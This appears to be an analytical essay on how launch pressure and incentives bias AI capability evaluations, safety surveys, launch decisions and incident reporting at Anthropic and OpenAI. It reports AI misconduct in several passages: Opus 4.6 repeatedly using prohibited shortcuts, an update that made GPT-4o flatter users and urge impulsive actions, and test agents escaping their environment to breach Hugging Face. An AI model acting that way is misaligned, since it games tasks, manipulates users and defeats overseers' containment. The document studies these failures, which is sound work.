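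A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out what it can do. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model had to make low-level computer code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. This was more than double its result with the standard scaffold. Evaluators who had tried only the standard scaffold would therefore have recorded a speedup of less than 214-fold, well below the 300-fold threshold.

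Elicitation has no natural end, because somebody might always find a better scaffold. In practice a deadline usually ends it, and a team will probably accept the deadline more readily if the scores so far are reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged working under time pressure on Opus 4.6. Its staff used the model itself to debug the tests and analyze the results, and the company warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

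Some runs go wrong in ways that leave it unclear whether the model has the ability. Anthropic found grading failures and problems with submission format. In two parts of the code-speeding test, Opus 4.6 kept using methods the instructions prohibited. To see how much the treatment of such runs can matter, suppose a model makes 30 attempts at a task with a threshold success rate of 20%. Six attempts crash because of a fault in the test. Another six succeed, two of them through a forbidden shortcut.

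| | Shortcuts count as successes | Shortcuts count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out crashed runs | 6 of 24 (25%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Count crashed runs as failures | 6 of 30 (20%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

Each of these figures is defensible. A forbidden shortcut could count as a failure because the model hasn't done the task, or as a success because a criminal wouldn't care about the rules of the test. Evaluators who choose the scoring rule after seeing the results can also choose whether the model reaches the threshold.

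Anthropic limited this problem by running each evaluation 30 times and, in most cases, reporting the best score. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, so the best score can reveal an ability that the average would hide. The company also took the cautious step of pooling results from several versions of the model saved during training, which makes it harder to rule out a capability.

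A score near the threshold also needs interpretation. If the threshold is 50% and a model succeeds in 14 of 30 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The score is below the threshold, but it is weak evidence that the model's true success rate is too.

Evaluators may also change the threshold they judge results against. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts wrote laboratory plans with the model's help, and fewer critical failures meant a more capable model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important signal. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better represented the difficulty of carrying out a complex plan. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6, so the change did not affect the result. But the average with the previous model had been 5.6,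 about one failure above the old threshold. A later model with an average of 3 would fall below the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic's reason for the change may be good, but it is hard for outsiders to judge because a company can have a good reason and a convenient one at the same time. The groups testing Opus 4.6 also had three days, one fewer than those testing its predecessor, so the extra failures could reflect a less helpful model or less time.

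Finally, someone has to summarize the results in a sentence and decide how many of the earlier choices to mention with it. If each of the five decisions had just two defensible options, evaluators could assess the same model in 32 defensible ways.

### When models pass the tests

Many rule-out tests are deliberately easier than the threshold. A model that can't complete a few hours of research can't replace a researcher, but a model that can may still lack other abilities the job requires, so a pass is much less informative than a failure. Researchers call a test saturated once models routinely pass it.

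To illustrate the effect on an assessment with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and any model with the ability would pass a certain test 98% of the time.

- If only 10% of models without the ability would pass, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 30% to 1%.
- If 90% of models without the ability would pass, a pass raises the estimate from 30% to just 32%.

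A colleague who started at 5% would end up at 5.4% after the same pass on the saturated test. The two would disagree almost as much as before, so the assessment would depend mostly on whose opinion the company accepted.

Anthropic was close to this position by November 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule out the capability straightforwardly. Anthropic therefore also relied on general impressions of the model and a survey of 18 staff who used it heavily, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level research job.

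By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic said these tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out. Some biology tests had the same problem. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to reach the lower of two warning levels on all six short computational biology tasks. On another set of biology questions, nobody knew what score should count as a pass. Anthropic declined to base a strong rule-out on that test, partly because of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes keep people from noticing that an important threshold has been crossed. This effect closely resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

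Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Relying on judgment can be reasonable, because people who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that a short test would miss. Anthropic also argued that measuring a model's effect on the company's own research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. But judgment is also more open to bias. In the forensic experiment by Murrie and colleagues, which side hired the experts affected personality scores more than scores based mostly on recorded facts.

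### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff to imagine three months of improvements to the model's scaffolding and tools. Would Opus 4.6 then have a better than 50% chance of being a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field? Their first answers were:

| Answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
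| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted all five people who had given one of the last two answers. It had a reason to query several of them, who had said elsewhere in the survey that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had barely improved their own productivity. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary of the results, the company reported that 0 of 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

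This survey, meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, was the main basis for the rule-out. Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would prevent a rule-out, though it broadly expected a model over the threshold to receive many, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 might not have been enough, so Anthropic could perhaps have reached the same conclusion without contacting anyone, but nobody can check this without a number fixed beforehand.

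The choice of participants could also have affected the answers. The earlier survey covered only heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. The company recognized that people with less experience of a model know less about what it can do. A wider sample suits a threshold about entry-level research in general, but it may also produce lower estimates from people who haven't seen the model at its best.

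Staff said they doubted the model because it struggled to revise plans when it received new information, lost track of large codebases and lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions. Yet several respondents thought it had enough raw power for entry-level work, and it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some human guidance. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

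Anthropic called the case for a rule-out more tenuous than for any previous model, said the model was in a "gray zone", and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. It also published the split in the first answers. Otherwise, outsiders would have known only about the 0 of 16.

The decision also had limited practical consequences. A model over the threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic prepared a report on those risks anyway and published it shortly after the launch. Staff therefore had less reason to avoid a "yes" than if it had meant canceling the launch.

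### METR's criticisms

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, to support the claim that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had seen the full list of questions and summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five staff. It rated a problem "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

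| Problem with the survey | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning anything below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic re-asked only people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
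| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

The coarse answer options are a serious weakness because ruling something out requires much more confidence than "unlikely" conveys. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

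METR doubted staff judgment because of its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It especially doubted that people could estimate the most that better elicitation could get from a model they had used only briefly. The code-speeding test supports this concern, since someone who had seen only the standard scaffold would have had little reason to expect another one to double the result.

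The missing answer belonged to one of the five people Anthropic contacted. That person never directly said the model was below the threshold, although Anthropic told METR that the person was "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR included this problem in its original review but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

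The survey's wording was closer to a hint that produces anticipatory compliance. Its title referred to ASL-4, the level of safeguards associated with the threshold, and staff read in the opening that their answers would be a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't think it was inappropriate to mention the purpose, but thought the title and opening could make people somewhat more likely to give answers that supported ruling ASL-4 out. The table's label could lead them to understate the model's capabilities. A respondent who worries about AI risk might react the other way, and no comparison group received neutral wording, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

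METR also questioned what Anthropic chose to measure. AI could speed up research enormously without completely replacing any researcher, for example if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people set the direction. So even a correct answer to the survey's question would not have ruled out the danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

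Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it doing so. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the original Risk Report alone. So the survey's result was most likely correct, but Anthropic had not shown that the result would have been different if the model had been dangerous.

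### Why it matters whom Anthropic re-asked

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five staff, though it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, re-asking only the people who answered one way can change a result.

Suppose everyone is a little unsure, and anyone who has to answer again changes their answer 30% of the time. At the start, five people give a high-risk answer and eleven give a low-risk one.

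- If Anthropic re-asks all 16, an average of 3.5 of the five keep their high answers and 3.3 of the 11 switch to high ones, for a total of 6.8.
- If it re-asks only the five, an average of 3.5 high answers remain.

The same people with the same doubts appear almost twice as worried in one case as in the other. The people doing the follow-up can cause this difference without preferring either answer, if they find one kind of answer more surprising and check it more carefully.

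However, random changes of mind don't fully explain what happened at Anthropic, where at least four of the five people moved to a low-risk answer. If each had a 30% chance of changing, four or more would do so only about 3% of the time, so something must have moved them in the same direction. Each would need a roughly 70% chance of changing for this to happen about half the time.

Some of them most likely did misunderstand the question, as Anthropic said, given their inconsistent answers elsewhere in the survey. But if the question was so easy to misread, some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a higher threshold than Anthropic meant. Anthropic would have had just as much reason to contact anyone who answered "unlikely" but reported a huge increase in productivity.

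An employee who receives a follow-up about one particular answer can guess that the answer was unexpected, and may know that it complicates the launch. They might soften it to be agreeable, or think again and sincerely conclude that they had been too optimistic about the model. Anthropic's description of people who were "more pessimistic" about the model "upon reflection" fits either a good correction or a shift toward the expected answer. The original answers at least record what each person thought before the conversation, and such a record is usually missing when a judgment changes. They don't show what people would have answered without knowing the survey's purpose.

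### A numerical threshold

Anthropic's assessments had changed considerably by the summer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the version of the company's safety policy that took effect in July 2026. A model crosses it when two conditions hold. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be, or look likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the work rather than from something else, such as more computing power.

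This addresses METR's point that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. Someone still has to choose how to measure progress, which earlier period to compare it with, and how much of the increase to attribute to AI, although a number seems to leave less to opinion than a phrase like "fully automate". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives figures from METR's later study of progress at Anthropic. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst could therefore place the company above or below the threshold without making a mistake.

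Anthropic had a similar wording problem in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered the period up to mid-July. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

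The two versions resemble the invented evaluator's choice between "we found no clear evidence" and "we could not exclude". "Not yet" matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader of the public report would not have learned how close or uncertain that guess was. The doubts had at least reached the fuller internal document, though, and it was the public that received the simpler statement, so this isn't evidence of upward distortion.

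Outside experts read the evidence less favorably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the confidential evidence, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time of METR's study. Anthropic had just stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Some of the disagreement arises because the Risk Report stopped in July, while METR's study continued into October. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers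 at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Other measures were inconclusive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the commentary site ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives results from a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and a newer model for internal use scored 62.8%. Such a test can show improvement between models, but someone still has to decide what score would amount to a dangerous speedup.

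thezvi expects labs to revise a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous but is technically below the line. The blogger doesn't object to every revision, since a rule that a company can never relax has to be weak from the start. But the standard for changing one should be high, especially with a model waiting, because people rushing toward a release will come up with rationalizations. That is a prediction about motives rather than a finding, but it identifies the moment when a revision deserves the most suspicion.

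Anthropic's staff continued to give estimates in informal Slack polls in October 2026, voting with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. Most of the METR team thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These numbers measure different things, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Colleagues can also normally see who left an emoji, a problem the February survey didn't have. The popular answer at a company that is proud of its model may be a high one, so social pressure doesn't always lead staff to understate what a model can do.

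Later system cards have included more outside evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, and whether the new model would. Its evidence included five tasks it ran over ten business days. But METR did not check whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so that judgment remained with the company.

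Labs can also differ in what they do while it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. After OpenAI's early announcement about Astra, anyone who thought the model was below the threshold had to prove it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold but admitted that it didn't know by how much. It then prepared the extra risk report as if the model might be above the threshold, which made the outcome depend less on whether 16 people had judged correctly.

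## How could it bias the decision that a model is ready to launch?

If a company has no launch date in mind, the people in charge can ask whether a model is safe and wait for an answer before launching it. Once there is a date, the launch goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. Thiokol's engineers were in this position the night before Challenger flew.

As a launch date approaches, delaying becomes more expensive, so the same evidence can lead to a different decision. In an invented example, a serious failure would cost a company 100 units, a delay would prevent it, and the company delays whenever the expected loss from failure is greater than the cost of waiting. Two months before the launch, a delay costs 2 units, so any chance of failure above 2% justifies one. On the last day, after the company has briefed journalists and made promises to customers, a delay costs 20 units,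 so the chance must be above 20%. A tester who finds a 10% risk would therefore stop the launch two months before the date but not on the last day. Each decision makes sense at the time, but the company raised the threshold itself by making promises before it had the results.

Staff can also infer from a leader's enthusiasm which result would be welcome. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote a list of complaints that she apparently shared with Sam Altman, the chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as saying that the company's approach was to "do-everything and do it fast" under constant pressure to change priorities. She often heard from Altman that the company was moving too slowly, but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. Staff who hear this know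 that the boss wants speed and can't check much of what they report, so they have both a reason and an opportunity to shade their reports. But Murati was complaining about management rather than safety, and her list is also an example of someone putting criticism to her boss in writing instead of shading it.

### Three explanations for a launch that goes ahead on time

Suppose the invented evaluator's company launches its model nine days later, as planned, and the model turns out to be dangerous. From outside, it would be hard to tell which of these had happened:

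| | What the decision-makers heard | What an investigator could find |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to test | An accurate account of thin evidence | A short schedule and few tests |
| Evidence overruled openly | The evaluator's real doubts | A warning, and a decision to launch anyway |
| Evidence softened on the way up | Something milder than the evaluator knew, or would have concluded without knowing the date | A reassuring report, and perhaps an earlier draft |

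Upward distortion occurs only when evidence is softened on its way to the decision-maker. A chief executive who allows one week for testing, or who launches despite hearing a warning, may be reckless but has not been misled.

Short testing schedules and open overruling by management can still lead evaluators to soften their findings later. With less testing, more results need interpretation, which leaves more room for a favorable reading. Like the adviser in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model, evaluators who have lost several arguments may start to raise only the concerns they expect management to accept. Management would then see fewer disagreements before each launch and might conclude that the models were getting safer.

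### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known case of a short schedule. According to a Washington Post report, also carried by the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol, designed to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post's sources were three people who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests started, and one of the three pointed out that the company did not yet know whether the model was safe to release. The testing took a week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week* quotes a source as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

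OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline*. But a representative of the company's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

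These statements are compatible, because a team can complete every required step in a week and still learn less than it would have in a month. If a flaw shows up in one test session out of 200, a team that runs 100 sessions in a week has a 39% chance of seeing it. A team that runs 400 sessions in four weeks has an 87% chance. Either team could truthfully report finding nothing, and a reader who didn't know the number of sessions would give both reports the same weight.

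It is also hard to say how much testing is enough. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, a live blog. Without an agreed standard, nobody can easily prove that a week was too short.

The complaints about GPT-4o concern the schedule, not the content of anyone's report. But inviting staff to a party before the tests strongly hinted at the expected result. Testers who knew about the party may have interpreted ambiguous results more favorably. An investigator could check this only by comparing the testers' first notes with what management received.

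### Doubts that lost to good metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers heard doubts about an update to GPT-4o and launched it anyway, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model tried too hard to please users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

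The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

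Before the launch, OpenAI used several kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | What it found or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
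| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI described the decision it then faced as "should we withhold deploying this update despite positive evaluations". That wording treats launching as the default, which only strong enough doubts would prevent. The company launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

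The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and user trial over the experts. The user trial was especially poor evidence on this point because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well in such a trial.

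Such a result should count for little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavior problem, and experts feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. If they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a problem rises from 5% to about 14%. If users like a flattering model as much as a balanced one, a successful trial leaves that chance unchanged. But a manager who counts two favorable results against one vague doubt will probably feel reassured.

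OpenAI's decision is easier to understand if it often faced such doubts. According to the newsletter Interconnects, strange models are common in AI development, a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release, and relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. With the numbers above, a company that stopped every time its experts felt uneasy would stop a third of its updates, and 86% of those would have been fine. Waiting a few days to investigate a routine update would still have little downside, since users already have a working model.

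The decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts, so this was mainly a case of openly overruling them rather than upward distortion. But "slightly off" is very mild wording. The testers may have had only a vague feeling, or they may have toned down stronger doubts because the scores looked so good. OpenAI's account doesn't include their original notes, so we can't tell from it which is true.

The review process also limited what counted as a reason to stop a launch. OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. Reviews of personality and general behavior were less formal than reviews of recognized safety risks. A tester who disliked the model's personality could therefore say so, but could not cite a rule for stopping the launch.

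OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a possible reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for updates it considers small. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

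Giving testers more power should make their doubts harder to dismiss, but it could also make testers more reluctant to voice them. A tester might casually say "This feels a bit off" when nobody has to act on it, but hesitate when the remark could cancel a launch that colleagues have worked on for months.

### OpenAI's deployment safety board

Some of the most serious allegations about launches at OpenAI are that leaders skipped or misdescribed reviews. The company had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release, and a joint safety committee with Microsoft, its main investor at the time.

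In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. A version of GPT-4 also went live in India before the safety board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists this among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the model posed little risk but that the precedent mattered.

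A dispute about GPT-4 Turbo came up in the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, said in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion was in question.

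Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had included the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they fired Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he knew little about the dispute firsthand. All the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but later realized his knowledge was secondhand.

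Accounts conflict on whether the model had a safety review before release. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released it without one, according to the Piedmont Exedra. But AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* says Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway. If so, the alleged false statement did not prevent the review, because Murati checked it with someone else.

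Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company. Murati now also runs a rival AI company. She called her concerns about Altman "completely management related", and The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among top executives* says she had wanted him to remain chief executive. That makes it less likely that she invented the story to get rid of him, but it doesn't establish what he said or why.

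Even if all these allegations are true, they don't show staff shading evidence to please a boss. Altman's alleged statement to Murati went down the hierarchy. His alleged statement about the three enhancements went up to the directors, so it would count as upward distortion, but by a chief executive misleading his supervisors. In other cases the directors were told nothing. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

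Testimony from another former director, Tasha McCauley, comes closest to describing an effect on staff. She said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty, the Piedmont Exedra reports. Employees who see a leader treat a safety review as an obstacle may well learn to do the same. But McCauley was describing what others had told the board, and she didn't identify here a safety report that anyone changed.

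Information can also become more alarming on its way up, as Sutskever's memo to the directors shows. It said that Altman had been pushed out of the start-up investor Y Combinator for creating chaos. Sutskever based this claim on what Murati had told him about a conversation with their colleague Brad Lightcap, and he included it without asking Lightcap. He "fully believed" Murati at the time. Under oath, he later described secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

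### Why softened evidence rarely becomes public

People outside a company can learn that testing time was short if the testers complain. They can learn that a company openly overruled its testers if it explains its mistake or a court demands documents. A softened finding is less likely to produce a complaint, because the decision-maker is satisfied with the report and the evaluator may be too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". The lack of a clear public case is therefore only weak evidence that softening is rare before launches.

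Williams and Scurrell (2026) go further in *The Watchtower Imperative*, asserting that companies design evaluations "to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery". They support this with an argument about commercial incentives and a list of harms from released products. But they also argue that testers, who are mostly adult technical professionals, overlook how children and older people will use a product. Honest testers could make that mistake even without a launch date, so the harms don't show that anyone adjusted an evaluation to please management.

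Their paper also mentions that in mid-2026 companies rapidly released, suspended and re-released models that could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. They attribute this cycle to capability disclosures and trade policy, and say no independent body could contest the decisions. A suspension over trade policy reveals very little about whether employees had doubts before the launch. OpenAI's early warning about Astra's cyber capabilities is more informative, because it shows that an unwelcome finding got through before the company had finished testing.

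### Who can stop a launch?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, management normally makes the final decision on a launch, though Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone who wants to stop a launch therefore usually has to persuade the chief executive, who probably helped choose the date.

Anthropic is unusual in describing a separate risk officer in any detail. When Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers in 2025, Anthropic received 75% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median score was 0%. Seven developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies commit to in writing, so a developer with a powerful risk officer could score badly if its framework didn't mention one.

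Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. If a framework states only that a company may consider a pause, an evaluator can't tell from it which findings would be enough to cause one. The evaluator has to guess which findings management would accept as grounds for a pause, and when the launch date is known, it is easy to guess that very few would qualify.

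A risk officer with a veto could stop a chief executive from launching despite a warning. An officer who could also move the launch date could give evaluators more time. Neither power would help if someone had already summarized the three near misses as "no clear evidence" before the report reached the officer.

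## How could it bias incident reporting?

To find out how often things go wrong, managers usually have to count the reports that staff file. That number falls when there are fewer incidents, but also when staff report fewer of them. If managers have made clear that they want a low number, staff can lower it without making anything safer.

### Fewer incidents or fewer reports?

For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. Recorded error rates varied about tenfold between units. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but units whose staff rated their managers more highly tended to have more recorded errors. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and judged how openly people talked about mistakes. The more open units generally had more recorded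 errors. Edmondson concluded that staff there were probably more willing to admit errors, so more errors were detected.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each one had really made. A unit with sicker patients gives more drugs, so it has more chances to get one wrong. Stronger evidence comes from studies that compare official reports with a second source.

Probst and Estrada (2010), in *Accident under-reporting among employees*, surveyed 425 workers in five industries with high injury rates. For every accident the workers reported to their employer, they left 2.48 unreported, so employers heard about roughly 29% of accidents. Under-reporting was worse where workers thought the company cared less about safety or where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. All of these data were self-reported, and a worker who is angry with an employer might both rate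 it badly and remember more accidents.

An earlier study of construction companies by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) avoided some of that problem by comparing official injury logs with medical claims. Companies with a good safety climate left out 47% of recordable injuries, and companies with a poor one left out 81%. If one company of each kind had 100 such injuries, the first would record 53 and the second 19, so a regulator who relied on the logs would inspect the company with the better safety climate.

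Workers may leave incidents unreported to please the boss, but also because they dislike paperwork or think a small cut isn't worth mentioning. Underreporting lowers the count whatever the reason, so managers who congratulate a team on its low number may be rewarding it for not reporting incidents.

The count is even less reliable at an AI lab. Injured workers know they are hurt, but a model can misbehave in one of thousands of test runs without anybody noticing. If staff notice half of all incidents, recognize half of those as important, and report half of those, managers learn of one in eight. Better monitoring would then raise the count even if the models behaved as before.

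### Four choices in an incident report

Someone who does file a report still has a lot of freedom in writing it. Suppose a model under test reaches an outside website that it should have had no access to, and no obvious harm follows. The engineer who writes this up has to make at least four choices:

| Choice | Milder version | More alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count? | A fault in the test setup | A safety incident |
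| How severe was it? | Nobody suffered any harm | The barrier around the model failed |
| When did it start? | The day an engineer noticed it | The first similar event in the logs, five weeks earlier |
| What caused it? | A wrong network setting | A model that looked for a way out while nobody was watching |

All of these descriptions could be true of the same event. Deciding whether it counts as an incident matters most, because if it doesn't, no one records a severity rating, start date or cause that people higher up could question. Near misses are especially easy to leave out, since there is no victim to complain.

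If the engineer rates severity by the harm that occurred, near misses will also look trivial. If one escape in 50 leads to serious damage, the engineer will record the other 49 as harmless, although all 50 show the same weakness.

The start date affects who looks responsible. An event that began and ended on the same day sounds like bad luck, but one that lasted five weeks suggests somebody should have stopped it. The cause affects what the company has to do next. Someone can correct a network setting in a morning, whereas a model that looks for ways out might need more training and miss its launch date. An engineer who knows the launch date has a reason to stop investigating after finding the wrong setting.

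### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.) The test environment should have kept them off the internet. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described several occasions on which its staff had seen signs of trouble:

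| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
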